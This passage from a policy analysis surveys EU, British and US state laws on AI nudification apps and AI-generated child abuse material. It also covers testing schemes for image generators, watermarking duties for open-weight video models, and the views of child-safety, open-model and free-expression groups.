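The EU's ban took effect a few days ago. It prohibits companies from putting AI systems on the EU market if they are intended to create NCII or AI CSAM or lack reasonable measures to prevent this, and it prohibits deployers from using AI systems to make such material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

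Two of the Act's definitions limit the ban's effect on open-weight models. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban probably doesn't apply to an individual making clips at home. The Act also treats a model as one component of an AI system, so the ban may not cover a developer who publishes only the weights. It would probably cover an app or a Hugging Face Space built on them, but regulators have not yet settled this.

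In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, created offences aimed at nudify tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, from October 2026, is guidance for police on using these offences. The offences could apply to a hobbyist who builds and shares such a tool, as well as to a company.

Minnesota passed a similar ban in May 2026. It prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify pictures or videos with it. Ding and colleagues read the law as covering apps but not the models behind them.

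### Models and add-ons

The strictest law on models themselves is another part of the British *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It will be an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which should include a LoRA. Just having the file at home will be an offence, whereas the US appeals court ruling protects some private possession of AI-generated abuse images.

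The phrase "made or adapted" appears to leave out general-purpose models. Downloading Wan 2.2 to make holiday clips is not an offence, nor is Alibaba's publishing it, but fine-tuning it on abuse images is. Hosts have a defence if they did not know what a file was and removed it promptly once they found out. This gives a site like Hugging Face a reason to act on reports, but little reason to search for illegal files itself.

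In late August, the official text still marked this offence as not in force. The law firm DWF lists "image generators" among the provisions now in force, but it may mean the separate offences on nudify tools.

Arkansas's Act 827, passed in 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer that lacked reasonable safeguards if someone used its image-generation technology to make a sexual deepfake. Of the laws discussed here, it comes closest to making developers liable for what other people do with released weights. But it is unclear which safeguards count as reasonable when users can remove most of them, and a US state would struggle to collect damages from a developer in China.

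Tennessee instead makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed to create the sexual material its law prohibits. Ding and colleagues point out that an app built for abuse that nobody has used could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. A general-purpose video generator is the opposite case, because people have used it for abuse even though its developer did not design it for that.

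The EU has been negotiating a revised directive on child sexual abuse since 2024. The European Parliament's position, adopted in 2025, would make it a crime to create, possess or share AI systems designed or adapted mainly for such abuse. Like the similar British offence, it would not cover general-purpose models.

### Testing

The Crime and Policing Act also lets the British government authorise organisations to possess child-abuse image generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do. This addresses the legal obstacle described in the previous section. If developers tested models under such an authorisation before release, they could find problems while they still controlled every copy.

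The scheme permits testing but does not require it. Developers who don't want to know what testing would show can opt out, so the scheme may miss the companies whose models most need testing. Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax are also based outside Britain. An approved body could test their models after release and publish the results, which would help model-sharing sites decide what to host.

### Labels and watermarks

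The EU AI Act's transparency duties require providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form and deployers to disclose deepfakes. The duties began to apply in August 2026, though the EU gave some existing systems more time. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Home users can delete separate watermarking code, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build a lasting watermark into the weights. One way is to train the decoder, the part of the model that turns compressed data into pixels, to mark every frame. But a user can fine-tune the decoder or swap in an unmarked one. Cropping, re-recording or heavy compression may also weaken the mark. No study seems to have measured how often video from open-weight models loses its watermark in practice.

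A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a video is real, but platforms can still use watermarks to label clips from people who never tried to remove them.

Labels do much less for victims of sexual deepfakes. A woman whose colleagues share a fake video of her gains little if the file is labeled as AI-generated. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) found serious limitations in how a US government report on managing synthetic content deals with open-source face swaps and nearly 200 nudify programs.

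### What the different sides want

Child-safety groups want developers to have binding duties before they release a model. When the British government announced the testing scheme in November 2025, the children's charity NSPCC welcomed it but said testing should not be optional. The case for acting early is strong for AI CSAM because every later measure has to deal with copies already in circulation, and the harm starts before anyone can report it. Cui and colleagues also want everyone in the chain, including developers, to act, and say that Stable Diffusion and Wan lack effective protections.

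Advocates of open models prefer rules on use and distribution. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned that liability for downstream harm, and some watermarking rules, would burden open developers most, because they can't control what others do with their models. This position is compatible with strict laws on nudify apps and on add-ons made for abuse. But enforcing such rules depends on finding the people who break them, and the most harmful users share files in private.

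Free-expression groups object mainly to the removal rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued that the Take It Down Act has too few protections against false complaints and that its 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete content before checking complaints. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against NCII and supports criminal penalties for it, also warned that people could misuse the removal process. The concern extends to political misuse, since President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

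Civitai's ban, made under pressure from payment firms, raises a related objection. It covered every model of a real person, whatever its purpose, and users had no court to appeal to. Two of the models that people re-uploaded depicted Vladimir Putin, whom someone might well want to mock. But most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities, and a narrower ban would have required Civitai to judge each uploader's intent.

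The sharpest disagreement is over general-purpose models such as Wan. No known safeguard withstands determined fine-tuning, so a law that let developers release only models that nobody could use for abuse would in effect ban open-weight video generators. A less strict law could require developers to filter sexual content from the training data and publish the results of fine-tuning tests. The filtering would still prevent some users from generating lawful adult content. None of the laws in the table explicitly requires either step.
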